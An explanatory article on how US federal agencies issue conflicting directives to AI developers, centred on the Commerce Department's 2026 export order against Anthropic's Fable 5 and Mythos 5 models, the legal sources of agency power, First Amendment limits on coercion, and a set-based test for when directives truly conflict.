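# Conflicting government directives to AI developers

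## The agencies that can direct an AI developer, and their powers

AI developers in the United States receive orders, contract terms and requests from many parts of the federal government, and these sometimes conflict. The most public case in 2026 involved Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On March 3, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now styles itself the Department of War), determined that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was nevertheless using Anthropic's most powerful model by April, according to two people cited in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On June 12, the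 Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

A directive is any message from a government body that tells a developer to do or not do something, whether or not the law backs it. A binding directive has a legal power behind it, so a developer who ignores it breaks the law or a contract. Directives conflict when the developer cannot satisfy all of them. Whether a directive is binding, and whether two directives conflict, depends first on who issued them and with what authority.

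In late June the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners that officials had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico.

### Who they are

Eight bodies matter most. President Trump set out much of their current division of labor in two documents in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is an executive order on the cyber risks of advanced models, and its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) governs AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. Most of the binding legal powers are older than both documents. The table below lists Commerce twice because two of its offices deal with developers and only one can compel anybody.

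| Body | Mission | Main legal power over a developer | What it typically wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Deter and fight wars | Contract terms; statutes under which it can shut out a supplier as a supply-chain risk | Models it may use for every lawful purpose and that no vendor can switch off |
| NSA | Break foreign codes; protect military and classified systems | Security rules for those systems, which reach the vendors that sell into them | Early access to every strong model |
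| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Coordinate the intelligence agencies | Security rules and contracts for intelligence systems; no general power over private firms | Dependable models for analysts; since October 2026, incident reports from AI labs |
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Keep sensitive technology from adversaries | Export licenses, with civil and criminal penalties behind them | A say over which foreigners can use a model |
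| Commerce: CAISI, the AI testing center | Measure models and develop standards | None; it works by agreement | Access to models before release |
| Treasury | Protect the financial system | Economic sanctions; the chair of the committee that reviews foreign investment | Fixes for banks' software before attackers find the flaws |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinate federal cyber policy from the White House | None over companies | A common plan that the other agencies follow |
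| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Protect consumers and competition | Lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices; compulsory demands for information | True claims about what a product does and how it treats users' data |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Regulate communication by wire and radio | Rules and licenses for carriers, broadcasters and equipment; its reach over AI models is doubtful | Reliable networks; at the President's request, it is also to consider a national disclosure standard for AI |

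The agencies on this list with the most interest in AI models are not the ones with the most power over them. CAISI's job is to test models, but it cannot require developers to provide them. The center, which has gone by CAISSI since autumn 2026, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). The NSA is far larger but is in a similar legal position toward companies that do not sell to it. In August, one of its top officials said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Under the White House order, the NSA's director decides which models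 count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber abilities. Developers of those models may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. BIS, which the order does not mention, can stop a foreign customer's access by sending a letter.

Officials can also have informal influence that their legal powers don't reflect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but he was the official Amazon dealt with when it had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross reportedly thinks Treasury is already too involved.

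The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is not in the table but shares responsibility for the June order's testing program. It can issue Binding Operational Directives, but these apply to civilian federal agencies, so they affect a developer only through its government customers. CISA has lost a third of its staff under the present administration, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

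### Where the powers come from

An agency can compel a private company only where a law or agreement allows it. The clearest source of authority is a statute that covers the company directly. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department maintains the lists of technology that requires a license to export, and a company that exports without a required license breaks the law even if it has never sold anything to the government. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which helps explain how an export order could apply to Anthropic's own staff.

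An agency's statutory power is strong but narrow, and the agency has to show that it used the right statute in the right way. After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon used two statutes to exclude Anthropic, so the company challenged each designation in a different court. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August 2026. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

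Congress gives other powers to the President, who delegates them to a department. For example, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorizes the President to impose sanctions, and Treasury runs the sanctions programs. A president can also assign tasks to agencies by executive order, but the order cannot create powers over private companies beyond those that Congress or the Constitution provides.

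Trump's order of June 2 divided a new task among several agencies but left their existing powers in place. It directed Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up classified tests and a voluntary framework for developers, and gave Commerce a consulting role through its standards institute. Section 3 disclaims any authority for "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. Ten days after the order, Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic, "effectively creating a licensing regime", as Axios put it. The text does not support reading this as a breach of the order, because the disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes the export powers Commerce already had.

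A president can also assign an agency work that its statute may not authorize. In section 6 of the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, issued in December 2025, Trump told the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC's own statute, the Communications Act of 1934, concerns communication by wire and radio. It is unclear whether the act covers companies that train language models, and the President's instruction cannot settle that question.

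Government contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. The White House memorandum requires officials to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which military and intelligence staff depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, the Pentagon, the DNI and other agency heads must order an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, for example for testing or for sharing intelligence about threats. A developer could ignore these requirements only if it has no federal business, does not hope for any, and does not supply a firm that has it.

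Some messages seem to rest on none of these foundations. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, headed by DNI Jay Clayton, with the FTC's chairman and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its leaders, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two weeks the force had told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The DNI does not regulate private companies, and the accord that AI executives had signed at the White House a few days before the announcement was voluntary. It is unclear which legal power the government could use to punish a lab that did not report. A lab that also sells to the Pentagon might still report incidents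 rather than risk punishment.

### Why the missions pull apart

Congress, presidents and departments set up these agencies at different times to deal with different harms. Officials answer for the harms assigned to their own agency, but seldom for the problems their decisions cause other agencies. Agencies can therefore disagree even when their officials are competent and acting in good faith, although incompetence and bad faith may also play a part.

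Officials responded in different ways to the Mythos models' skill at finding security flaws in software. Treasury saw it as a danger to banks. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, Fortune (2026) reported. The NSA used the model. BIS acted after another company apparently warned that foreign adversaries could get around the model's restrictions, according to the Brennan Center. The Pentagon's leaders had a separate dispute with Anthropic over how Claude could be used. They wanted it for all lawful purposes, and the company wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Each of these positions makes sense given the job of the people who held it, but together they left the company supplying the defense establishment while being shunned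 by it.

An agency's order can also have side effects on another agency's work. In the White House memorandum of June 5, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The Commerce letter, which came a week later, did not require Anthropic to cut off American users, but the company could not tell them from foreign users on its public product, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense (2026). The restriction on foreigners therefore took two of the strongest American models away from Americans, some of whom would have used them to find and patch weaknesses.

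Dividing the work among more or fewer agencies would not remove every such tension, because some arise within a single agency. The NSA, for example, breaks into foreign systems and also protects American ones. A newly discovered flaw in widely used software can help it break into foreign systems, but also puts the American systems it protects at risk.

Trump's advisers seem to have recognized part of the difficulty. The June order provides for a clearinghouse under Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The memorandum requires agencies to "coordinate and deconflict engagements with industry partners", but only "when practicable". A developer cannot enforce this duty, because both documents disclaim any right that a private party could assert in court.

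### Proposals that assume one regulator

Much writing on AI governance ignores all this and discusses what "the government" should require. This was already common before the disputes of 2026. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to create a federal agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke a license. Later that year Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing by an independent oversight body. The debate that followed mostly concerned whether licensing would be too strict or would favor large firms. Few people asked what the new agency would do if the Pentagon wanted to buy a model that the agency had refused to license.

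The administration makes the same assumption in its own texts. Under the White House order, developers can "engage the Federal Government" to learn whether a model falls under the framework, and can "provide the Federal Government with access" to it before release. It is not obvious which agency they should contact. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA as the lead agency for the tests and Treasury as the lead for the framework through which developers submit their models, while the Brennan Center reads the order as making Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for testing. If specialists in Washington read the order differently, a company's lawyers may too. The White House memorandum's phrase about changes "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" creates a sharper version of the same problem. If Commerce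 wants a developer to alter a model quickly for security reasons, but the Pentagon relies on the existing version and has not agreed, the memorandum has no rule for deciding whose approval counts.

Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico in June 2026 that there was a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS. He was objecting to ad hoc decisions and one-off licenses, and a published procedure would help with those. It would help less if two agencies each followed their own procedures but gave a company conflicting directives.

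The most explicit recent proposal comes from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The Center describes confusion over who tests models and who has the final say, and says Congress could address it by creating an "independent authority dedicated to testing and potentially licensing advanced AI models". Such a body could well test models better than CAISI can on $10 million a year. But BIS would still control exports, and the Pentagon would still choose its suppliers and write its contracts. Unless Congress moved some of those powers to the new authority or let its decisions override theirs, developers would have to comply with one more agency.

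## When a government message binds a developer

A developer that hears from several agencies needs to know which messages it can lawfully ignore. That depends more on the form of the message than on the seniority of the sender. A phone call from a cabinet secretary may have no legal force, while violating a condition of a routine export license can be a crime.

### The forms, ranked by legal force

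| Form | Example | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The penalties in the act, which include fines and up to 20 years in prison |
| Published rule | The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS issues under the act | The same penalties |
| Order to one company | The Commerce letter to Anthropic of June 12, 2026 | The same penalties, if the order is lawful |
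| License condition | A limit on who may use an exported chip | The same penalties, and possible loss of the license |
| Contract term | A clause letting the Pentagon use a model for all lawful purposes | Termination, damages, perhaps exclusion from later contracts; normally no crime |
| Voluntary commitment | A promise to let CAISI test a model before release | Usually nothing, though the FTC can sue if a public promise deceives consumers |
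| Request | The White House's objection to wider access to Mythos | Nothing in law |
| Informal threat | An official's warning that export controls may follow | Nothing in law, unless officials carry it out |

The first four forms carry much the same penalties under export law. Willfully violating any regulation, order, license or authorization issued under the 2018 act is a crime, according to a Justice Department court filing, and Commerce can impose civil fines even for violations that were not willful. The forms differ in how easily a company can challenge them. A court will strike down a statute only if it violates the Constitution. A rule must also stay within its statute, and an order to one company must stay within both the statute and the rule.

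A company that receives such an order therefore faces the full penalties for disobeying it, even though the order's legal basis may be weak. The company can ask a court to block the order, or it can disobey and argue later that the order was unlawful. Few executives would risk disobeying when a conviction could mean prison. In practice, an order binds its recipient until a court blocks it or the agency withdraws it.

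Requests and threats matter because of what the official might do next, so developers cannot assume it is safe to disregard the items at the bottom of the table.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's dispute with Commerce in June 2026 involved nearly every form in the table. In the weeks before launch, the company tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, for thousands of hours in total by its own count. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

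On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to say that users might be able to bypass the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Officials spent hours the next day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw its latest model, an official said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

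The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a license for a named export, without making a general rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must get a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by NewsTimes, reports that he warned of civil and criminal penalties. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

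Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1 with a new filter that blocked more cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones.

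The withdrawal came with conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments. Breaking one of them might not be unlawful in itself, but it could bring back an order that Anthropic would be legally required to follow.

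### "Explicit approval" and a voluntary order

Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to deploy Fable 5. Administration officials say Anthropic failed to "honor" the June 2 White House order on cyber risks, which set up voluntary testing. Axios reported both statements in the same article.

Officials say Anthropic knew that someone might bypass the safeguards, released the model anyway and then brushed off their concerns. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), quotes him as saying that Anthropic put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several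 sources who said officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for the June order. One official added that the company had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach.

A source close to Anthropic denied a retreat and told Fox Business that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic itself said the reported bypass gave access to no abilities unique to Mythos, and that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. It had said at launch that no developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass.

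Both sides seem to have given too much weight to a nonbinding message. The June order created no duty to submit a model, and the agencies' deadline for setting up the formal process was in August, so in June developers had little to comply with beyond the order's general aims. The approval was no more binding, since no law required Anthropic to get permission before launching Fable 5, and it is unclear which agency gave the approval or whether the official could speak for BIS. A company that relies on an official's assurance sometimes has a defense against punishment for past actions, but that would not have stopped Commerce from restricting Anthropic's later actions.

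Even within Commerce, the evaluations are hard to reconcile with the order. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since very strong safeguards can still leave a risk that a regulator won't accept.

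### Whether Commerce had the power

Commerce has often used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

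Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license for particular exports by notifying a company that those exports are too likely to serve a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, and adds others, such as Iran and North Korea, by reference. It defines the end use narrowly, as work on certain military items that is meant to support a military intelligence organization.

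It is hard to read section 744.22 as banning a Canadian programmer from using a chatbot. Commerce's best argument probably rests on the word "diversion", because a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as a Canadian programmer if Anthropic can't tell who its users are. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual support to the finding of risk, but knows of no precedent for using this provision to impose a worldwide requirement. The letter told Anthropic how to apply for a license, but the company had little reason to expect one because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

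The other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act. In it, Congress told Commerce to control emerging technologies and let it use "interim controls", such as a notice to one person that an export needs a license. That example describes an is-informed letter almost exactly, but the controls apply only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" (US Code, 2023), and subsection (a) requires a process involving several departments and a period for public comment.

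The most natural reading is that Commerce can skip writing a regulation only if the agencies have already identified the technology. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) lists all their questions). Kessler later told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. His answer is reasonable for section 744.22(b), which requires no such review, but it doesn't justify relying on section 4817 unless the agencies had already identified models of this kind.

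Section 4817 has another, less noticed limit. Paragraph (b)(4), as reproduced by FindLaw, forbids Commerce to use the section to control technology described in the part of the sanctions statute that bars the President from restricting "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes the bar on the President, but describes it as a limit that the export regulations lack. If Commerce relied on section 4817, it would have to address the open question of whether a language model or its answers are informational materials.

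### Whether using a model is an export

Both authorities cover exports and transfers, so Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export or transfer. Its earlier advisory opinions support the opposite view. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider was not sending the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask customers for their nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this to customers who use a program on a remote server without downloading it.

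These opinions don't settle the matter. The official who signed the 2009 letter warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The provider in that case could not see what its customers were running, while here Anthropic runs its own model, screens requests and keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days. The 2014 opinion also left open the possibility that using a program remotely exports technology, as opposed to software. The regulations define technology broadly enough to cover some kinds of information.

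Rozenshtein sets out the government's most promising theory, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. An answer sent to a foreign user would then be an export. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone build. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

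Commerce could also argue that using a model reveals the technology inside it, because a rival can use many of the model's answers to train its own. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this argument weak. Someone with enough patience can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreign national in the United States is not an export under the regulations.

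The case for the order was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked with the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, because giving them controlled weights plausibly counts as an export under existing rules. It was weakest for the millions of people who only typed questions and read answers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked the power to do this, though legislators sometimes pass a bill merely to remove doubt.

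Taken together, these points suggest that the order more likely than not exceeded Commerce's authority, at least for ordinary users.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic objected publicly to the order but obeyed it. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on June 23 in federal court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond what the export statute allowed. Legion blamed the government rather than Anthropic, writing in its complaint that Anthropic had acted "under threat of enforcement consequences" (quoted in TechRadar's *Way out of line*).

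Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers, confirms that Legion dropped the case after it regained access. No court ruled on the letter. A company in Anthropic's position would also find it harder than usual to sue, because Congress exempted most actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge agencies. The company could still claim that an agency exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

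Commerce can therefore use the same theory again. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

### Requests without an order

Officials had already tried asking Anthropic to limit access to a model. In the spring of 2026, the company planned to expand access to an earlier Mythos model from about 50 organizations to about 120, and the White House told the company it opposed the plan. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried about misuse. They also feared, as any large customer might, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's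 own use of the model.

The objection may have delayed the expansion, but not for long. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access by early June. It is unclear whether the White House changed its mind or Anthropic went ahead regardless. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had always worked closely with the government on expanding access.

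The request to OpenAI had a clearer effect. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a "short-term step" toward a wider release within weeks. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating, while Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved them, which would give officials more control. Sam Altman wrote that the process wasn't "quite" the one OpenAI thought optimal. No license requirement or order was reported, so OpenAI could apparently have legally released the model to everyone, but it had seen Commerce shut down a competitor's products two weeks earlier.

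### Persuasion and coercion

Officials may ask companies to do things, and argue and complain if they refuse, but the First Amendment limits officials' freedom to threaten them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban a book or fine anyone, but its notices mentioned that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. He stopped selling the books, and their publishers sued. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor had technically been free to refuse.

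*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator with real power. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would understand the official to be threatening government action to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

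On these factors, the White House's objection to wider Mythos access looks like persuasion. Officials gave reasons, and there is no report that they threatened anything at that point. According to the White House, the administration threatened export controls a few weeks later, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Officials had now named a consequence that their government could impose. The source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that customer's access without needing the threat.

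The call on June 12 is harder to classify. A 90-minute deadline sounds like a demand, and Anthropic had recently heard a threat of export controls. Once Lutnick sent the letter, the company had a formal order, and the main question became whether he had the authority to issue it. The GPT-5.6 request falls in between. Nobody has reported an explicit threat to OpenAI, but Commerce had just sent Anthropic a formal order, and OpenAI's lawyers would have been negligent to ignore that.

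Even so, a developer would probably struggle to win a case under *Vullo* over any of these messages. That decision covers threats meant to punish or suppress speech, and the government would say it wanted to stop cyberattacks. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. Anthropic might do better if it could prove that officials used the security concern as a pretext to punish its public criticism of them. OpenAI would have a weaker claim, since it apparently agreed to the staged release and there is little sign that officials objected to its views.

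The think tank CEPA criticized the June order against Anthropic, but it accepts that voluntary frameworks may need tools with "real coercive weight" behind them. That may be right as policy, but it means a developer cannot tell from the word "voluntary" what it can refuse. OpenAI could lawfully have declined the request about GPT-5.6, but it might then have received a letter like Anthropic's the same afternoon.

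## What counts as a conflict between directives

Anthropic called Commerce's June order disproportionate when it shut off its two models to comply, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. The order may have been disproportionate, but nobody has reported that another agency ordered Anthropic to keep the models running. The company faced one very costly directive rather than two that it could not both satisfy.

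### A test for conflict

A directive permits some of the actions a developer could take and rules out the rest. Directives conflict when there is no action that they all permit and the developer can carry out. If F is the set of actions the developer can carry out and P₁, …, Pₙ are the sets of actions that the n directives permit, the directives conflict exactly when F ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ is empty.

Suppose a developer has already released a model and can serve everyone (A), serve only US persons (B), or shut the model down (C). US persons are roughly citizens and permanent residents. The table shows which of these options each of three imaginary agencies would accept.

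| Action | Export agency: no foreign users | Supply agency: no interruption for US users | Consumer agency: equal treatment of all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Serve everyone | No | Yes | Yes |
| B. Serve US persons only | Yes | Yes | No |
| C. Shut down | Yes | No | Yes |

The export and supply agencies disagree about A and C, but both accept B, so the developer can satisfy these two agencies by serving only US persons. If the developer cannot check its customers' nationality before the deadline, B is no longer feasible. The export agency rules out A and the supply agency rules out C, so the two directives now conflict, even though their wording has not changed.

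Whether directives conflict can therefore depend on the developer's technical capacity and on how much time it has. A developer that can verify identities, run separate versions for separate customers or quickly restore an older model has more ways to comply with every directive. A company that cannot check millions of customers in an afternoon might manage it in two months, so an agency can sometimes end a conflict by extending its deadline. Officials may have little sympathy for a developer whose conflict arises because it never built ordinary identity checks, though it is hard to say how much a company should spend preparing for orders that nobody has issued.

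With the consumer agency's directive added, no action is acceptable to all three agencies. Each pair of agencies still has one action that both accept: B for export and supply, C for export and consumer, and A for supply and consumer. A legal team that compares directives two at a time would therefore miss the conflict.

Whether directives conflict also depends on how detailed the developer's list of options is. When Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organizations, he permitted something between B and C. If the supply agency in the example cared mainly about hospitals and power companies, the developer might satisfy both that agency and the export agency by serving only those customers, without checking the nationality of the general public. A developer should look for such options before announcing that its orders conflict. It should also ask the agencies what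 they meant, because a vague directive may permit more than it seems to.

The test covers requests as well as binding directives. An order can conflict with a request just as it can with another order, but a developer can legally resolve a conflict with a request by following the order.

### Situations that resemble conflict

Agencies can disagree without giving a developer conflicting directives. Suppose CAISI tests a model and reports no objection to its release, and BIS then bars foreign users. CAISI allowed the release but did not require it, so the developer can satisfy both agencies by blocking foreign users. The company may feel misled, especially if it spent money because of the clearance, but it knows what it is allowed to do.

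Two agencies may also impose separate burdens. If the NSA wants a classified test on government machines and CAISI wants a different test using its own methods, the developer can do both and launch later. The demands conflict only if the developer lacks the resources to meet both, for example if both agencies need the same few engineers with security clearances in the same week. The difference between a burden and a conflict is a matter of degree, and companies will probably call a task impossible sooner than agencies will.

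A reversal is not in itself a conflict, because only one directive is in force at a time. An agency might tell a developer in March to block all questions about software flaws, then tell it in May to allow them so that hospitals can patch their systems. Commerce also reversed itself when it restricted Anthropic's models and later withdrew the controls. A reversal creates a conflict if the agency forgets to cancel the old directive, or if the developer cannot undo its earlier compliance in time. For example, a company that gave a partner its model weights at an agency's request may be unable to get every copy back.

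Lastly, agencies may address their orders to different parties. The Pentagon could forbid its contractors to use a model in defense work while Treasury asks the developer to offer the model to banks. Both the contractors and the developer can comply. But an order to another party can still limit what the developer can do. If one agency tells a cloud company to stop hosting the model, the developer may be unable to follow another agency's instruction to keep it running.

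### How courts test for conflict between federal and state law

American courts have long dealt with a related problem, conflicts between federal and state law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, federal law prevails, and lawyers call this preemption. Courts look for a conflict in two main ways.

One way to identify a conflict is to ask whether a person could obey both laws. In the US Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963), California barred the sale of avocados with less than 8 percent oil. Federal rules judged the maturity of Florida avocados by picking date, size and weight, so some fruit passed the federal test and failed California's. The growers argued that a federal certificate should protect them from the stricter state rule. The Court disagreed because they could have met both rules by leaving the fruit on the trees longer. The rules therefore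 imposed a double burden but did not conflict. As an example of true impossibility, the Court described a federal ban on avocados with more than 7 percent oil alongside California's ban on those with less than 8, a combination no avocado could satisfy.

Later cases depended on what courts considered possible for a company. In the US Supreme Court case *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her forearm after a clinician injected an antinausea drug, and a Vermont jury found the drug's warning inadequate. The drug's maker, Wyeth, said it could not have changed a label that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. But an FDA rule let makers of brand-name drugs strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterward, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the change. The Court called impossibility "a demanding defense" and ruled against the company.

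In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court found a conflict between state and federal law for makers of generic drugs, because federal law required their labels to match the brand-name ones. The companies could have asked the FDA to help change both labels, but the Court held that this possibility did not count, because it considered only what a company could do "independently", without an agency's special permission. By that standard, a developer that needs an export license to serve foreign customers cannot serve them until it has one. The rule makes sense for a judge who must decide which law applied to past conduct. A developer still trying to avoid a conflict should apply for the license anyway, since a quick approval would remove the conflict.

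The Court has also refused to treat giving up a product as a way to comply. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), a jury had awarded more than $21 million to a woman after a generic painkiller left her disfigured and nearly blind. A lower court had reasoned that the manufacturer could have obeyed both state and federal law by not making the drug. The majority replied that almost any conflict would disappear if companies could be expected to stop making the product. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that compliance was "not literally impossible", since the company could leave the state or pay the damages, though he accepted that such pressure might obstruct a federal goal.

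The set test leads to the same conclusion as Breyer's reasoning. If the export and consumer agencies in the example leave a developer no option but to shut down, they have treated it harshly, but it can satisfy both by shutting down. The majority's worry is weaker here because AI developers cannot always stop. The contract terms that the White House memorandum calls for would forbid some of them to switch off a model, and drug companies seldom have customers with that kind of clause.

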